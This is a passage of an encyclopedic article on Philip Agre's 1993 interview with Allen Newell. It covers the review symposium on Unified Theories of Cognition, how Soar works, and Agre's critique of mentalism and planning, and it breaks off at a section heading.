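# Philip Agre's Interview with Allen Newell on Unified Theories of Cognition

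## The interview, the book and the review symposium

"Interview with Allen Newell" is a conversation between two American computer scientists who disagreed about the nature of thought. Allen Newell had helped found artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1950s and had spent nearly four decades building programs meant to work like the human mind. Philip Agre, his interviewer, had trained in the same field a generation later and had come to believe that its basic picture of the mind was mistaken. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the interview in February 1993, on pages 415 to 449 of volume 59. Newell had died of cancer on 19 July 1992.

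Newell's last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), was the occasion for the interview. The journal published eight reviews of the book and a reply by two of Newell's collaborators, followed by the interview.

The text of the interview was not available for this account, and none of the sources used here reports what either man said in it. Newell's and Agre's views are therefore taken from their other writings, Newell's recorded recollections and colleagues who wrote about them.

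### The two men

Newell came to the study of the mind through air defence research. He took a physics degree at Stanford, spent a year studying graduate mathematics at Princeton, and in 1950 joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that worked on Air Force problems. There he and three colleagues built a full-scale simulation of an early warning station, with a real crew watching simulated radar screens, to study how such a group organises its work. He had first tried small laboratory experiments. In a June 1991 interview (Norberg, 1991, *An Interview with Allen Newell*), he said these had been too simple to bring out ordinary behaviour, partly because his subjects included first-rate mathematicians who worked out the answer and acted on it. He wanted a setting rich enough that people would have to behave as they do in real life.

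For the simulation, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw used a primitive calculator to print the radar maps, and so saw that a computer could arrange symbols as well as do sums. Then, at a seminar, Newell heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratories describe a program that learned to recognise letters. He always called this his conversion. *Allen Newell* (Simon, 1997) dates the seminar to September 1954, but Newell remembered it as mid-November.

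Herbert Simon, the author of that memoir, was Newell's closest collaborator. He, Newell and Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which was running by the summer of 1956 and found proofs for theorems in elementary logic. The General Problem Solver, which followed, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, looked in memory for an operation known to reduce differences of that kind, and applied it. It repeated this cycle until it reached the goal or got stuck. Newell and Simon took the method from the record of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems. Newell spent the rest of his career in Pittsburgh, at what became Carnegie Mellon University, and shared the 1975 Turing Award with Simon. He spent most of his last decade on Soar, the system at the centre of the 1990 book.

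Agre took his doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988. Agre (1997) recounted those years in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*. He had entered college early as a mathematics student, drifted into computing, and reached MIT knowing little beyond the two subjects. This gap troubled him enough that he took a year off to travel and read. He researched planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions before carrying it out. To find real examples, he began writing down small episodes from his day, such as washing the dishes. As he collected more of them, they looked less and less like anything in the planning literature.

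Agre turned to critics of AI such as Hubert Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman, and through them to philosophy and sociology. He concluded that the field should start from people's routine dealings with a familiar world. He rejected what he called mentalism, which is roughly the habit of treating human life as something that happens in an inner mental space, set against an outside world. He also worked with his fellow student David Chapman on Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising from moment to moment.

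By 1997 Agre described himself as a social scientist who studied the social and political side of computing. The archived list he kept at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he taught, supports this description. His subjects from the mid-1990s to 2004 include privacy, digital libraries, universities and internet politics. The list starts in 1995, after the interview.

### What the book set out to do

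*Unified Theories of Cognition* grew out of the William James Lectures that Newell gave at Harvard in 1987, but he had already made the complaint behind it in a 1973 paper, "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win". Most psychologists built a small theory for each experimental finding, and Newell warned that these theories would eventually have to fit together into one theory of the mind. In his tribute in the obituary *Allen Newell (1927–1992)*, the psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn remarked that the paper had been much cited but that only Newell had taken up its challenge.

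Newell used "unified theory of cognition" to mean one set of mechanisms that accounts for the whole range of human cognition. Simon reports that Newell thought existing experiments were already enough to determine much of the cognitive architecture, the fixed structure within which the mind's processing takes place, as distinct from the knowledge the mind holds. Newell thought new experiments would be well aimed only if a broad theory guided them.

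Newell argued for this by example. He took Soar, the architecture he had built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, and applied the same mechanisms to many sets of laboratory findings. Some concerned how quickly people make responses that take about a second or less, such as pressing a button whose position does or does not match the signal, or deciding whether an item belongs to a short list they have just memorised. Others concerned skills such as copy-typing. If one system could cover such different tasks, then theories of this breadth were possible, even if Soar itself proved wrong. Newell called Soar only "a candidate unified theory", and his final chapter argues that there must be many such theories on the way to a true one.

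### The February 1993 issue

The book was reviewed in a double issue that looked back at the journal's own history. In the opening article, *Artificial intelligence in perspective*, Bobrow (1993) explains that the fiftieth volume had come out in 1991. The journal had grown from one volume of 300 pages in 1970 to six volumes and almost 2,400 pages in 1991, and had published nearly six hundred papers. The editors wanted to find out what had happened to the ideas in the most influential papers, and most of the double issue consists of authors returning to their own earlier work. Newell contributed eight pages on the knowledge level, his name for describing a system by its goals and knowledge alone.

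The last two hundred pages concern Newell. *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 59* (1993), a contents page in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists every item below except the short introduction by Stefik and Smoliar.

| Pages | Author | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 251–259 | Herbert Simon | Memoir of Newell's entry into the field |
| 261–263 | Mark Stefik and Smoliar | Introduction to the reviews |
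| 265–283 | Michael Arbib | Review |
| 285–294 | Daniel Dennett | Review |
| 295–328 | Michael Fehling | Review: "Modeling Cognitive Competence" |
| 329–341 | Barbara Hayes-Roth | Review: "On Building Integrated Cognitive Agents" |
| 343–354 | Marvin Minsky | Review |
| 355–369 | Jordan Pollack | Review: "On Wings of Knowledge" |
| 371–373 | Dale Purves | Review: "Brain or Mind?" |
| 375–388 | Roger Schank and Menachem Jona | Review: "Issues for Psychology, AI, and Education" |
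| 389–413 | Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird | Response to the reviews |
| 415–449 | Philip Agre | Interview with Newell |

The editors chose reviewers from a wide range of fields. Dennett was a philosopher and Purves a neurobiologist. Arbib worked on computational models of the brain, and Pollack on connectionism, which builds intelligence out of networks of simple neuron-like units. Minsky had been in AI as long as Newell and had his own rival theory in *The Society of Mind*. In the 1991 recording, Newell recalled that he, Minsky and John McCarthy, all about the same age, had always been both cooperative and competitive. Purves's review of the book was three pages long, and Fehling's was thirty-four.

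Rosenbloom and Laird were natural people to answer. As graduate students, they had each worked with Newell on a central component of Soar, Rosenbloom on its learning mechanism and Laird on its general method of problem solving. They had also just surveyed Newell's career for *AI Magazine*. Their survey, *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), treats all his research as work on one question, the nature of the mind.

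Newell replied to critics of his book in another journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which had 26 commentators discuss the book. According to the obituary there, he completed his response during the last months of his illness. In the closing part of the *Artificial Intelligence* issue, the interview is the only piece in which Newell speaks for himself rather than being described by reviewers, friends or co-workers. The interview is also the longest item in the issue, by one page.

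### How the interview came about

It is unclear why the editors wanted an interview as well as a response, or when Agre and Newell talked. The obituaries, Simon's memoir and Agre's 1997 essay do not address either question. Since the interview accompanies reviews of a book from 1990, it most likely took place between the book's publication and July 1992. There is no evidence that the editors wanted to give Newell the last word because he was dying.

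Agre's part in it is easier to explain. He had already reviewed Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of how people use machines that became a central text for critics of planning, for the journal's book review column. *Contemplating Minds* (Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik, 1994) collects pieces from that column, and two of its three editors had introduced the Newell reviews. So the people behind the symposium knew Agre as a contributor who was on the opposite side from Newell in the argument over planning.

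The two men also had acquaintances in common and were involved in the same dispute, which was over situated action. This is the view that the order in what people do arises largely from interaction with their circumstances, not from carrying out a stored plan. Vera and Simon defended the symbolic view of the mind against it in a paper that acknowledged conversations with Newell and thanked two of their opponents, Agre and Suchman, for comments on drafts.

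That fits what Agre later wrote about the Carnegie Mellon group. He complained that most AI researchers dismissed outside criticism as beside the point, and he named Newell and Simon's group as the main exception, since its members would argue that the critic had the facts wrong. According to Pylyshyn, however, Newell disliked criticising other people's research and thought bad ideas were best met with silence, though he took criticism of his own work seriously. An interview may have suited him better than a polemic because he could answer objections without attacking anybody.

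MIT Press published two reprints in 1994. *Artificial intelligence in perspective* reproduces the whole double issue, and the publisher's description names Agre among the contributors to its closing section on Newell. *Contemplating Minds* has the eight reviews and the response but not the interview. The title of Stefik and Smoliar's introduction in the journal, "Eight reviews of Unified Theories of Cognition and a response", also omits the interview. Both omissions suggest that the editors regarded the interview as a companion to the reviews rather than as part of the review column.

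A second interview has almost the same title. Arthur Norberg, of the Charles Babbage Institute at the University of Minnesota, recorded it with Newell in Pittsburgh on 10–12 June 1991. This oral history is mostly about how computer science departments were founded and who paid for them, with long stretches on ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Norberg did not set out to dispute Newell's theory of cognition.

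### What the interview cites

Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit bibliographic data, lists 32 references for Agre's interview. That is a lot for a conversation, and it suggests that someone prepared the text in print for scholarly readers. The list shows which works the published text cites, but not who brought them up or what the two men said about them.

Some of the references are to early problem-solving programs, the line of work that Newell, Shaw and Simon had begun. Others are to manuals and formal specifications for Soar, so the interview probably covered Soar's workings in some detail.

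The references on planning relate to the work of both men. One is to STRIPS, a program by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state of the world to a desired one. Fikes looks back on it elsewhere in the same issue. Another is to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They held that behaviour gets its structure from a hierarchical plan in the organism. A morning, for example, divides into dressing, breakfast and letters, and each of these divides again, down to elementary actions. Agre regarded the book as the original textbook for AI's way of talking about plans, and he noted that Newell and Simon's early programs had encouraged its authors. He also thought that they used the word "plan" so loosely that any orderly behaviour would count as evidence for one.

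The list also includes Kenneth Craik and Philip Johnson-Laird, psychologists who explained thinking by mental models. On their account, a person carries a small working model of some part of the world and tries things out on it before acting. Agre had the same worry about "model" as about "plan". He wrote that the word had become so elastic in AI that one could hardly deny that knowledge consists in a model of the world, because any alternative a critic proposed would also be called a model.

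The remaining group covers reactive and situated behaviour, meaning programs and studies in which an agent responds to what is in front of it instead of following a plan made beforehand. This was Agre's own research area and includes Pengi. The references alone show that the interview went beyond Newell's book and included the literature of his critics.

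## Soar and what Newell meant by a cognitive architecture

### Architecture and knowledge

Newell took the word "architecture" from computer hardware. An ordinary computer repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. The circuits that do this stay the same whether the machine is calculating statistics or playing a game, and only the contents of its memory differ. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, applied the idea to people, whose cognitive architecture likewise stays the same whatever they are thinking about.

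An architecture alone does not predict what a person will do, because behaviour also depends on the person's goal, task and knowledge. Newell and his co-authors thought that if a perfect architecture applied everything a person knew to every choice, immediately and without error, psychologists could predict behaviour from goals and knowledge without mentioning the architecture. Real people are slow, forget things, make slips of the tongue and confuse one thing they have learned with another. On this view, much of psychology consists of cataloguing such effects of the architecture on behaviour.

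In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) had already proposed a way to describe a system without describing its architecture. Engineers can describe the same computer as electrical circuits, as logic operating on bits, or as a program operating on symbols, and each description has its own laws. Newell added another level above the program, which he called the knowledge level. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, goals and knowledge, and it obeys a single law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People reason this way when they say that a friend will fix the car because he knows about cars. They can predict this without knowing how his brain stores facts about cars.

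Knowledge in this sense has no format and no limit on its size. Newell left all questions of encoding to the symbol level below. He also presented the knowledge level as an approximation, because the principle of rationality does not determine what to do when two goals call for incompatible actions or when an action might not succeed. He added principles for some of these cases, such as preferring an action that serves two goals over an action that serves one, but concluded that no set of principles would always determine what an agent does.

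Since knowledge hides the architecture, Newell and his colleagues looked for it in very short tasks. A person who has 100 seconds to decide whether two names are the same could do it in several ways, but in a tenth of a second the mind's basic operations may allow only one. This is why response times matter so much in Newell's book.

### The case for one theory

In 1973 Newell complained that psychology had many small theories, and the complaint still applied two decades later. Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, argued that the field now had the tools to integrate them. He reasoned from the fact that one mind produces all the behaviour these theories describe. Even a simple act such as answering a question uses perception, memory, choice and movement together. A psychologist who models only memory has to make assumptions about the rest, and another psychologist can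 make incompatible ones. Psychologists have less freedom to do this if the same mechanisms must account for every finding.

Newell and his co-authors' second reason came from their experience with simulations. To make a simulation of thinking run, a programmer has to write many procedures for which there is no psychological evidence, and nothing in the finished program distinguishes these from the theory. They argued that a complete architecture removes this problem because every part of a model built in it is a claim about people. They added that many of Soar's claims were no doubt false, which they considered normal for a scientific theory.

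They also acknowledged that much was missing. They listed ten requirements that shape human cognition, including flexible behaviour, real-time action, language and learning. They could not yet say what the architecture would have to provide for the last three on the list: development from infancy, life in a social community and a sense of self. They also did not know whether emotion affects the architecture's design.

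### How Soar worked around 1990

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which is a set of states and the operators that change one state into another. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, each arrangement of the blocks is a state, and an operator moves one block. *In Pursuit of Mind* dates Newell's work on problem spaces to 1965, on chunking to 1981 and on impasses to 1983.

Soar has two memories. Working memory holds the current situation, including goals, recent perceptions and commands for movement. Long-term memory consists entirely of productions, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory. A production works much like an item of memory. Its conditions are the cue, and firing it retrieves the content. All the matching productions fire in parallel because Soar doesn't need to choose between memories. Most rule-based programs treat rules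 as actions, so they must choose one at a time. Newell and colleagues estimated that retrieval takes about 10 milliseconds, roughly the time they allowed for a neural circuit to operate.

Deliberate choice takes longer. It happens in a decision cycle, which runs as follows:

1. Productions that match working memory fire and add new material to it. The additions may match further productions, and firing continues until nothing new matches.
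2. Some of the new material consists of preferences, for example that one operator is acceptable, or that it is better than another.
3. A fixed decision procedure weighs the preferences and makes one choice, of a problem space, a state or an operator.
4. If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar has reached an impasse. It sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse and works on that subgoal in a problem space, using the same cycle. Another impasse there leads to another subgoal.
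5. When this work produces what the original choice lacked, the impasse ends, and chunking stores the result as a new production.

*Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (Lewis, Huffman and colleagues, 1990) puts the decision cycle at about 100 milliseconds. Soar never has to follow a stored list of steps. Each cycle depends on what Soar retrieves from the whole of long-term memory at that moment, so a new perception can change the course of action at any time. Newell and colleagues observed that an ordinary computer needs special arrangements to be interrupted, whereas the difficulty for Soar is staying focused.

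These time constants limit how Soar can explain an experiment. In a task devised by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, a person sees a few letters, say H, P and Z, then a test letter, and must quickly say whether it was among them. Responses take about 400 milliseconds plus 40 for each letter in the list, so about 520 milliseconds for three. The extra time per letter is the same whether or not the test letter was in the list. This is odd because a person who stopped searching at a match would check only about half the list on average. Researchers cannot tell from the data how people do the task, or even whether they check the letters one by one or all together.

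Soar allows fewer explanations. Choosing an operator for each letter would take far more than 40 milliseconds, so the whole search must happen within a single decision cycle, with one to three productions firing for each letter. In Act*, an earlier architecture by the psychologist John Anderson, each production takes about 100 milliseconds, so Anderson instead explained the effect by activation spreading through a network of memories. Both accounts fit the broad pattern, so this experiment alone gives little reason to prefer Soar, but it does show how an architecture can narrow the possible explanations.

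### An impasse with three blocks

This invented example of impasses and chunking is based on the steps described in Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). Blocks A, B and C stand separately on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Soar has a production that proposes moving a block onto another if the goal requires it and nothing is on top of either block. Two moves qualify, A onto B and B onto C. No production ranks them, so the decision procedure has a tie and Soar reaches an impasse.

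Soar now has the subgoal of choosing between the two moves. It also has productions that describe the effects of a move, so it can try each move on an imagined copy of the blocks. If A goes onto B first, Soar will have to take A off again before it can put B on C. If B goes onto C first, A can go straight on top to finish the tower. The subgoal therefore produces a preference for moving B onto C. This preference settles the original decision, so the subgoal disappears and Soar moves B.

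Chunking then works backwards from the preference, through the productions that led to it, and collects the facts about the original situation on which they relied. Those facts become the conditions of a new production and the preference becomes its action. Variables take the place of the particular blocks:

> If the goal is to have block x on block y and block y on block z,
> and x, y and z are different blocks with nothing on top of them,
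> and one proposed operator moves x onto y and another moves y onto z,
> then prefer the operator that moves y onto z.

The conditions omit the blocks' colours and their positions on the table because the reasoning never used them. When a similar situation comes up, this production fires along with all the others, and Soar chooses within one cycle, without an impasse.

The new production also works for taller towers. Suppose the goal is D on A, A on B and B on C, with all four blocks on the table. Soar proposes three moves, and the production fires twice. One firing ranks moving A onto B above moving D onto A, and the other ranks moving B onto C above moving A onto B. Soar therefore moves B onto C first, although it has never reasoned about four blocks. Laird notes, however, that what chunking learns depends only on the knowledge used in the subgoal, so chunking would preserve faulty reasoning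 there as a faulty production.

Lewis and colleagues used chunking to explain fluent reading. People read 200 to 300 words a minute, which leaves 200 to 300 milliseconds for each word. That is enough for two or three decision cycles, but not for long chains of subgoals. Their program, NL-Soar, works out an unfamiliar construction slowly and then handles similar ones using the chunks it has stored. In a preliminary test on a few sentences, about half of the chunks applied only to particular words, and most of the others were also fairly specific, so what the program learned from one sentence was of limited use for the next. A fluent reader would therefore need a very large number of chunks.

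### Objections and replies

Fehling (1993) subtitled his review of the book "Modeling Cognitive Competence". In linguistics, competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they do with it, including hesitations and mistakes. A theory of the mind that covered only competence would leave out much of what psychologists measure, such as errors and response times. Newell himself had applied the term to one part of his theory, knowledge, which he called a "competence-like notion" in his 1980 address. He pointed out how close this was to Noam Chomsky's use of the word.

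Newell, however, used the architecture to explain why performance falls short of competence. In *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition*, Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird (1993) also wrote that the knowledge level is too abstract for many purposes. They described Soar at three lower levels as well: its problem spaces, its architecture, and the program and hardware that run it. The worry about competence therefore applies most to explanations that rest on knowledge alone, and less to Soar's account of the Sternberg task, which deals with response times in milliseconds.

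In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism*, a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1992) doubted that problem spaces explain much, because they can describe almost anything. He compared the idea to a proposal that physicists state every problem in terms of particles, which would have brought no real progress until somebody added specific constraints. He also thought that a theory of human cognition needed a detailed treatment of language, and that Newell had offered only a sketch. Many of the features that Newell cited as evidence that Soar resembles a human mind, such as pursuing goals and being distractible, are shared by animals without language. Suppes also complained that Soar had no central place for probability, even though uncertainty affects perception, planning and learning.

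Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird collected the complaints from that journal into a list and paired many of them with recent research. They listed several projects on language, including NL-Soar, but none for uncertainty or consciousness. They acknowledged that such a list could not replace a systematic analysis of how well Soar matches the full range of human cognition.

Two years later, Cooper and Shallice (1995) made a critical assessment of that kind in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They thought unified theories were possible, but only with rigorous testing and very careful methods. In their view, Newell had not dealt with the difficulties that defeated the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, or solved the problem of irrelevant detail in simulations, which he and his colleagues believed a complete architecture would remove. Cooper and Shallice found Soar impressive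 as a body of research, but concluded that it was poorly specified as a theory and failed close empirical testing.

Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird had themselves described a weakness that supports the charge of poor specification. Anyone who builds a model in Soar must assume what the person being modelled already knows, and behaviour is extremely sensitive to that assumption. If the model fits the data badly, its builder can change some productions without changing the architecture. This matters less in tasks that take half a second, where there is little room for different methods. But Newell also applied Soar to arithmetic puzzles, syllogisms and the way children learn to predict which side of a balance beam will go down. Behaviour in these longer tasks depends mostly on knowledge, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the architecture.

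### Soar after Newell

Laird and others have kept developing Soar, and by 2022 it differed considerably from the system in Newell's book. Productions had been its only long-term memory, but Laird's team added a semantic memory for facts, an episodic memory that stores snapshots of experience, and a system for mental imagery. Soar can now also learn from reward by adjusting numerical preferences that estimate how well an operator will turn out. This gives it one way of handling the uncertainty that Suppes found missing. The developers have also rewritten chunking, but it does not operate on decisions based on numerical preferences, because those decisions may not come out the same way twice. According to Laird, most work with Soar has gone into building AI agents, though some researchers still use it for detailed models of human behaviour.

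## What Agre meant by mentalism, and his case against it

Mentalism usually means the view that beliefs, wishes and other mental states are real and help to explain what people do. Its best-known opponents were the behaviourists, who wanted a psychology of observable behaviour alone. Agre (1997), in *Machinery and dynamics*, the third chapter of *Computation and Human Experience*, uses the word more broadly, for any understanding of human life that rests on a metaphor in which every person has an abstract inner space, the mind, with a boundary around it. Perception enters the space through the boundary, and behaviour leaves through it. The contents of the space differ in kind from things in the outside world.

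By this definition, behaviourists are mentalists too. They refused to discuss the contents of the mind, but they still described a person as something that receives stimuli from outside and sends back responses. Cognitive psychologists described structures and processes inside the mind but kept the same boundary between it and the outside world. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre credits the French philosopher Michel Foucault with the idea of asking whether two opposing schools belong to a single system of thought.

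Agre was criticising a way of talking and the theories it leads to, not denying that people have minds. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) calls that denial "an awful thought" and accepts that people have machinery in their heads and often sit and think. The 1997 texts came out four years after the interview, so they cannot show how he presented his case to Newell. But the thesis already contains the definition, the alternative and much of the argument, so he held these views before the interview.

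### Putting the world in the head

Agre's case begins with the effect of the metaphor on research. His thesis describes a simple recipe in which researchers put a copy of whatever people have to deal with inside the head. If people think about the world, the program gets a model of the world. If they need to foresee what might happen, it gets a simulation, and if they have many options, it gets a process to search through them. The field's vocabulary makes this easy. Ordinarily, a person searches a place, such as a messy workbench where the tin-snips are buried, and a list is a piece of paper, but in AI both words name things inside a computer. Agre did not object to borrowing words in general, but he thought the trouble started when researchers used them to explain how people act in the world, because it was then easy to confuse the inner search with the outer one.

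None of this proves any particular theory wrong, since a metaphor can suggest true ideas as well as false ones. Agre acknowledged that mentalism "doesn't admit of formal disproof", because it is not a technical position. He thought this also protected mentalism, because when a project failed, researchers could blame the specific theory and keep the mentalist picture behind it.

He believed that Simon had once come close to the alternative. In a well-known passage, Simon describes an ant whose path across a beach is complicated because the beach is, though the ant itself is simple. Agre complained that Simon dropped this insight a page later, when he limited himself to cognition and turned to puzzles in which letters stand for digits. In Newell and Simon's models, people solving such puzzles keep track of their progress in short-term memory. Agre saw consulting one's own memory as the opposite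 of dealing with the outside world, though he acknowledged that Simon had since studied how people use scratch paper.

The same recipe explains orderly behaviour by saying that the person must have made a plan, which is a representation of the activity, and carried it out. Agre calls this the planning view in *Computation and Human Experience*. He holds instead that order emerges from people's interactions with their surroundings. People do use plans, he says, but a plan is only "one resource among many" for deciding what to do next.

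The thesis illustrates this with a stack of bowls. If someone keeps taking bowls from the stack and putting them back on top, the unused ones end up at the bottom after some weeks. The stack is then sorted by use, although nobody planned this or had to picture it. Agre called such a regularity a dynamic. He wanted researchers to look for dynamics first and propose mental machinery only when they had to, an approach he named interactionism. The example shows that order can arise without a plan, but not how much of daily life works this way.

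### Elastic words

Agre expected planning researchers to redescribe any example he gave them as planning. He traced this to Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who called a plan a hierarchical process but never gave "process" a technical meaning. They proposed that a plan was essentially a computer program, but soon also used "plan" for a rough sketch of a course of action, and in places for a simple feedback loop. Later AI researchers mostly used the word to mean a structure of symbols that a machine runs like a program.

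The word "plan" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, "people act on plans" means that they have programs stored in their heads, which could be false. The wide sense covers any behaviour with a purpose or a pattern, so no observation could count against the claim. Agre found that when he denied the narrow claim, his colleagues thought he was denying the wide one and saying that behaviour had no coherent order. He made the same complaint about "model", a word for which Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, had already distinguished two senses. In the loose sense, a model is anything that stands for something else, while in the strict sense it must share that thing's structure, as a model of the DNA molecule does.

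Agre had used both words himself. To explain how routines change, Agre (1985) wrote that people build a model of some aspect of what they already do and then form a better-informed plan of attack.

The elasticity argument shows that the wide claim is empty, but it doesn't refute the narrow claim, which can still be tested. The same argument can also be made against Agre's thesis that life is almost wholly routine, even when people face problems, make mistakes or do something new. If all of that counts as routine, then "routine" is about as elastic a term as "plan".

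Agre's argument is weaker against Newell than against most of the field. Agre complained that AI researchers made claims about knowledge or learning, said when challenged that they meant knowledge in general and not human knowledge, and then compared their programs with people anyway. He exempted Newell and Simon's group from this. Soar's explanation of the Sternberg task, for instance, depends on specific times for productions and decisions, which measurements could contradict. The broader idea that all thinking is search in problem spaces is more vulnerable to his argument. Suppes made a similar complaint, that problem spaces can describe almost anything.

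### Puzzles and kitchens

Newell and Simon's early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles. Agre thought this choice of tasks hid the problem of how an inner description stays connected to the thing it describes. For the purposes of a proof, a formula in memory hardly differs from the same formula on paper, because the program's symbols capture everything about the formula that could affect the result. But a description of a dirty plate may omit that the plate is greasy or is resting on a knife, and either fact could matter to the person who picks it up. Researchers who work only on proofs never have to face this problem, and Agre thought they came to treat the description and the thing as the same. He compared them with Descartes, whose examples of clear and distinct knowledge were mathematical.

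Agre recognised that formal tasks had a practical advantage, since computer vision and robotics were primitive and these tasks allowed research on thinking to start without them. But he objected to generalising from them. His thesis argued that Soar's states look manageable when they represent positions in a sliding-tile puzzle, but that representing arrangements of a kitchen would require a realistic model of the room. He thought there were good reasons to expect trouble, but no conclusive argument. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) accepted that treating the environment as a series of discrete choices works well for chess and theorem-proving, which leaves physical activity in dispute.

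### Washing the dishes

Agre collected small recurring troubles in a notebook, such as cutlery that kept sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. He gave only the bare episode, so the details in the two accounts below are invented.

On the planning view, the person wants clean dishes and plans to fill the sink, then pick up, scrub and rinse each item and put it in the rack. Each step divides into smaller ones, down to movements of the hand. The plan does not mention forks sliding towards the drain. To foresee this, the person would need a mental model that included the fork, the slope of the sink and the flow of the water. Otherwise they must notice that the sink no longer matches the model, stop, and make a new plan. Everything else that might slip, tip or break adds to what the model must contain.

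On Agre's view, the person wants the same result but isn't working through a list. The pile of dirty dishes shows what is left to do, and a full rack shows that it's time to dry. A fork near the drain is just the next thing that needs attention, so the person moves it. After a few evenings they start putting the cutlery on the far side of the sink before turning on the tap. Agre describes a similar change in his thesis. He left his coat on a filing cabinet outside his office, and the edge of the coat stopped the door from closing. Over the next three days he noticed the problem a little earlier each time, until he was putting the coat down clear of the door from the start.

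A defender of planning can answer that moving the cutlery first is a step in an improved plan, which is true in the wide sense of "plan". The two accounts still differ over how much the person has to keep in their head. If somebody rearranged the dishes while the washer was looking away, a washer following a stored plan should continue in the old order until something went wrong, while one guided by what is in view should adapt at once. Agre reported no such experiment. He used his stories as a source of ideas for programs and told readers that they need not believe them. The planning account also fits Soar poorly, since Soar makes a new choice in each decision cycle.

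### What RA and Pengi could do

Agre wrote the program RA, short for "running arguments", to show that an agent could act sensibly without carrying out a plan. RA uses a cartoon hand to move blocks in a simulated world. At every moment it chooses afresh what to do by weighing the arguments its rules produce for and against the possible actions. Reasoning from scratch each time would be slow, so RA records the reasons behind each new conclusion. When the same reasons hold again, it restores the conclusion without repeating the reasoning. This is efficient only if most moments resemble earlier ones, as Agre believed they do in ordinary life. Soar's chunking also saves the results of reasoning, but Agre thought the two systems too different for a direct comparison.

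Chapman wrote Pengi, with some help from Agre towards the end. It plays the video game Pengo. As Spector describes the game in *Situated Activity*, a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks, chased by bees that kill it if they get close enough. The penguin and the bees can kick the blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block crushes a bee in its path.

Pengi picks things out by their role in what the player is doing, such as "the bee I am attacking", whereas a conventional program might name each bee and record its position. Agre called this deictic representation, from the linguists' term for words like "here" and "this", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. When a different bee takes on the role, the same circuit handles it. The part of Pengi that chooses actions has no memory from one moment to the next, so it cannot store a plan or a map of the maze.

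By 1997 Agre thought that both programs repeated some of the confusions he had meant to escape. Both have a view of their worlds from directly above, as if from infinitely far away, which makes it seem natural for an agent to have the whole scene in front of it, whereas a person at a sink sees it from one side, with some things hidden behind others. RA's blocks also have their names written on them, so the program never has to work out which block its symbol "A" refers to. Agre had found the same confusion of a representation with its object in Newell and Simon's work.

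Pengi has more realistic vision, but it has no body and no real location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. It can keep track of a particular object only by following it across the screen. The game is also partly random, with opponents that attack the player, and it offers few of the stable arrangements that Agre thought people rely on. This makes the game a strange test for a theory of familiar routine. Agre admitted that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. His criticism of planning does not depend on the program, but he had less to offer as a replacement for planning.

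Matthew Ginsberg, who worked within AI, attacked "universal plans", which have a response ready for every situation, and extended his criticism to Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that activity does not require plans and does not necessarily benefit from them. Pengi was built to do without plans but was being discussed alongside a kind of plan, as one would expect from Agre's point about elastic words.

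Another difficulty is abstract thought. Agre's thesis deals only with adults acting alone in settled routines, and he conceded that it was weakest in areas that researchers generally considered central. He and Chapman believed that abstract reasoning grows out of concrete activity, but in an extract on Chapman's website, Meaningness, they treat how this could happen, even in principle, as an open question. The gap matters in a dispute with Newell because his tasks for Soar included syllogisms.

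### Whether everyday practice can be programmed

Agre assumed that a better description of everyday life could lead to better programs. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, doubts that everyday practice can be programmed at all. Agre had drawn on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who distinguished a tool in use from an object someone stops to look at. A carpenter at work attends to the job and hardly notices the hammer. With Pengi's roles, Agre tried to capture things as people meet them in use. Masís cites Hubert Dreyfus, who thought Agre had understood this part of Heidegger better than he had himself, but that Pengi turned things in use back into objects and rules. When a suitable ice block is close enough, a rule makes Pengi kick it. Pengi has no skill and learns nothing, and its programmers decided in advance what could matter in the game.

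Masís then argues more generally from Heidegger's view that a human life is not a fixed set of properties, because people partly make their lives by living them. Masís infers that there is nothing complete for a programmer to write down. He adds that anything a program could capture would not be what Heidegger was describing.

The criticism of Pengi is fair, and Agre himself wrote that the program did not understand what it was doing. But people wrote Pengi's rules by hand, and the criticism does not carry over to programs that learn what matters from experience. The general argument is weaker because Masís makes it true by definition, so no program could count against it. Agre found the same fault in the wide sense of "plan". Agre's aim was also more modest than the argument suggests. In his thesis he said that he was not trying to replicate human ways and did not believe it was possible.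 He built programs to find out which features of human activity are essential, based on what worked and what failed.

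## Where Newell and Agre agreed and disagreed

Before he interviewed Newell, Agre had compared Soar with his own programs in his 1988 thesis. Soar had only recently acquired ways to perceive and act at that time. The comparisons below cover five questions and are based on that thesis, Newell's writings and papers by other researchers in the dispute. They don't draw on any report of the interview, so any agreement between the two men is inferred from separate writings.

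### Where the order in behaviour comes from

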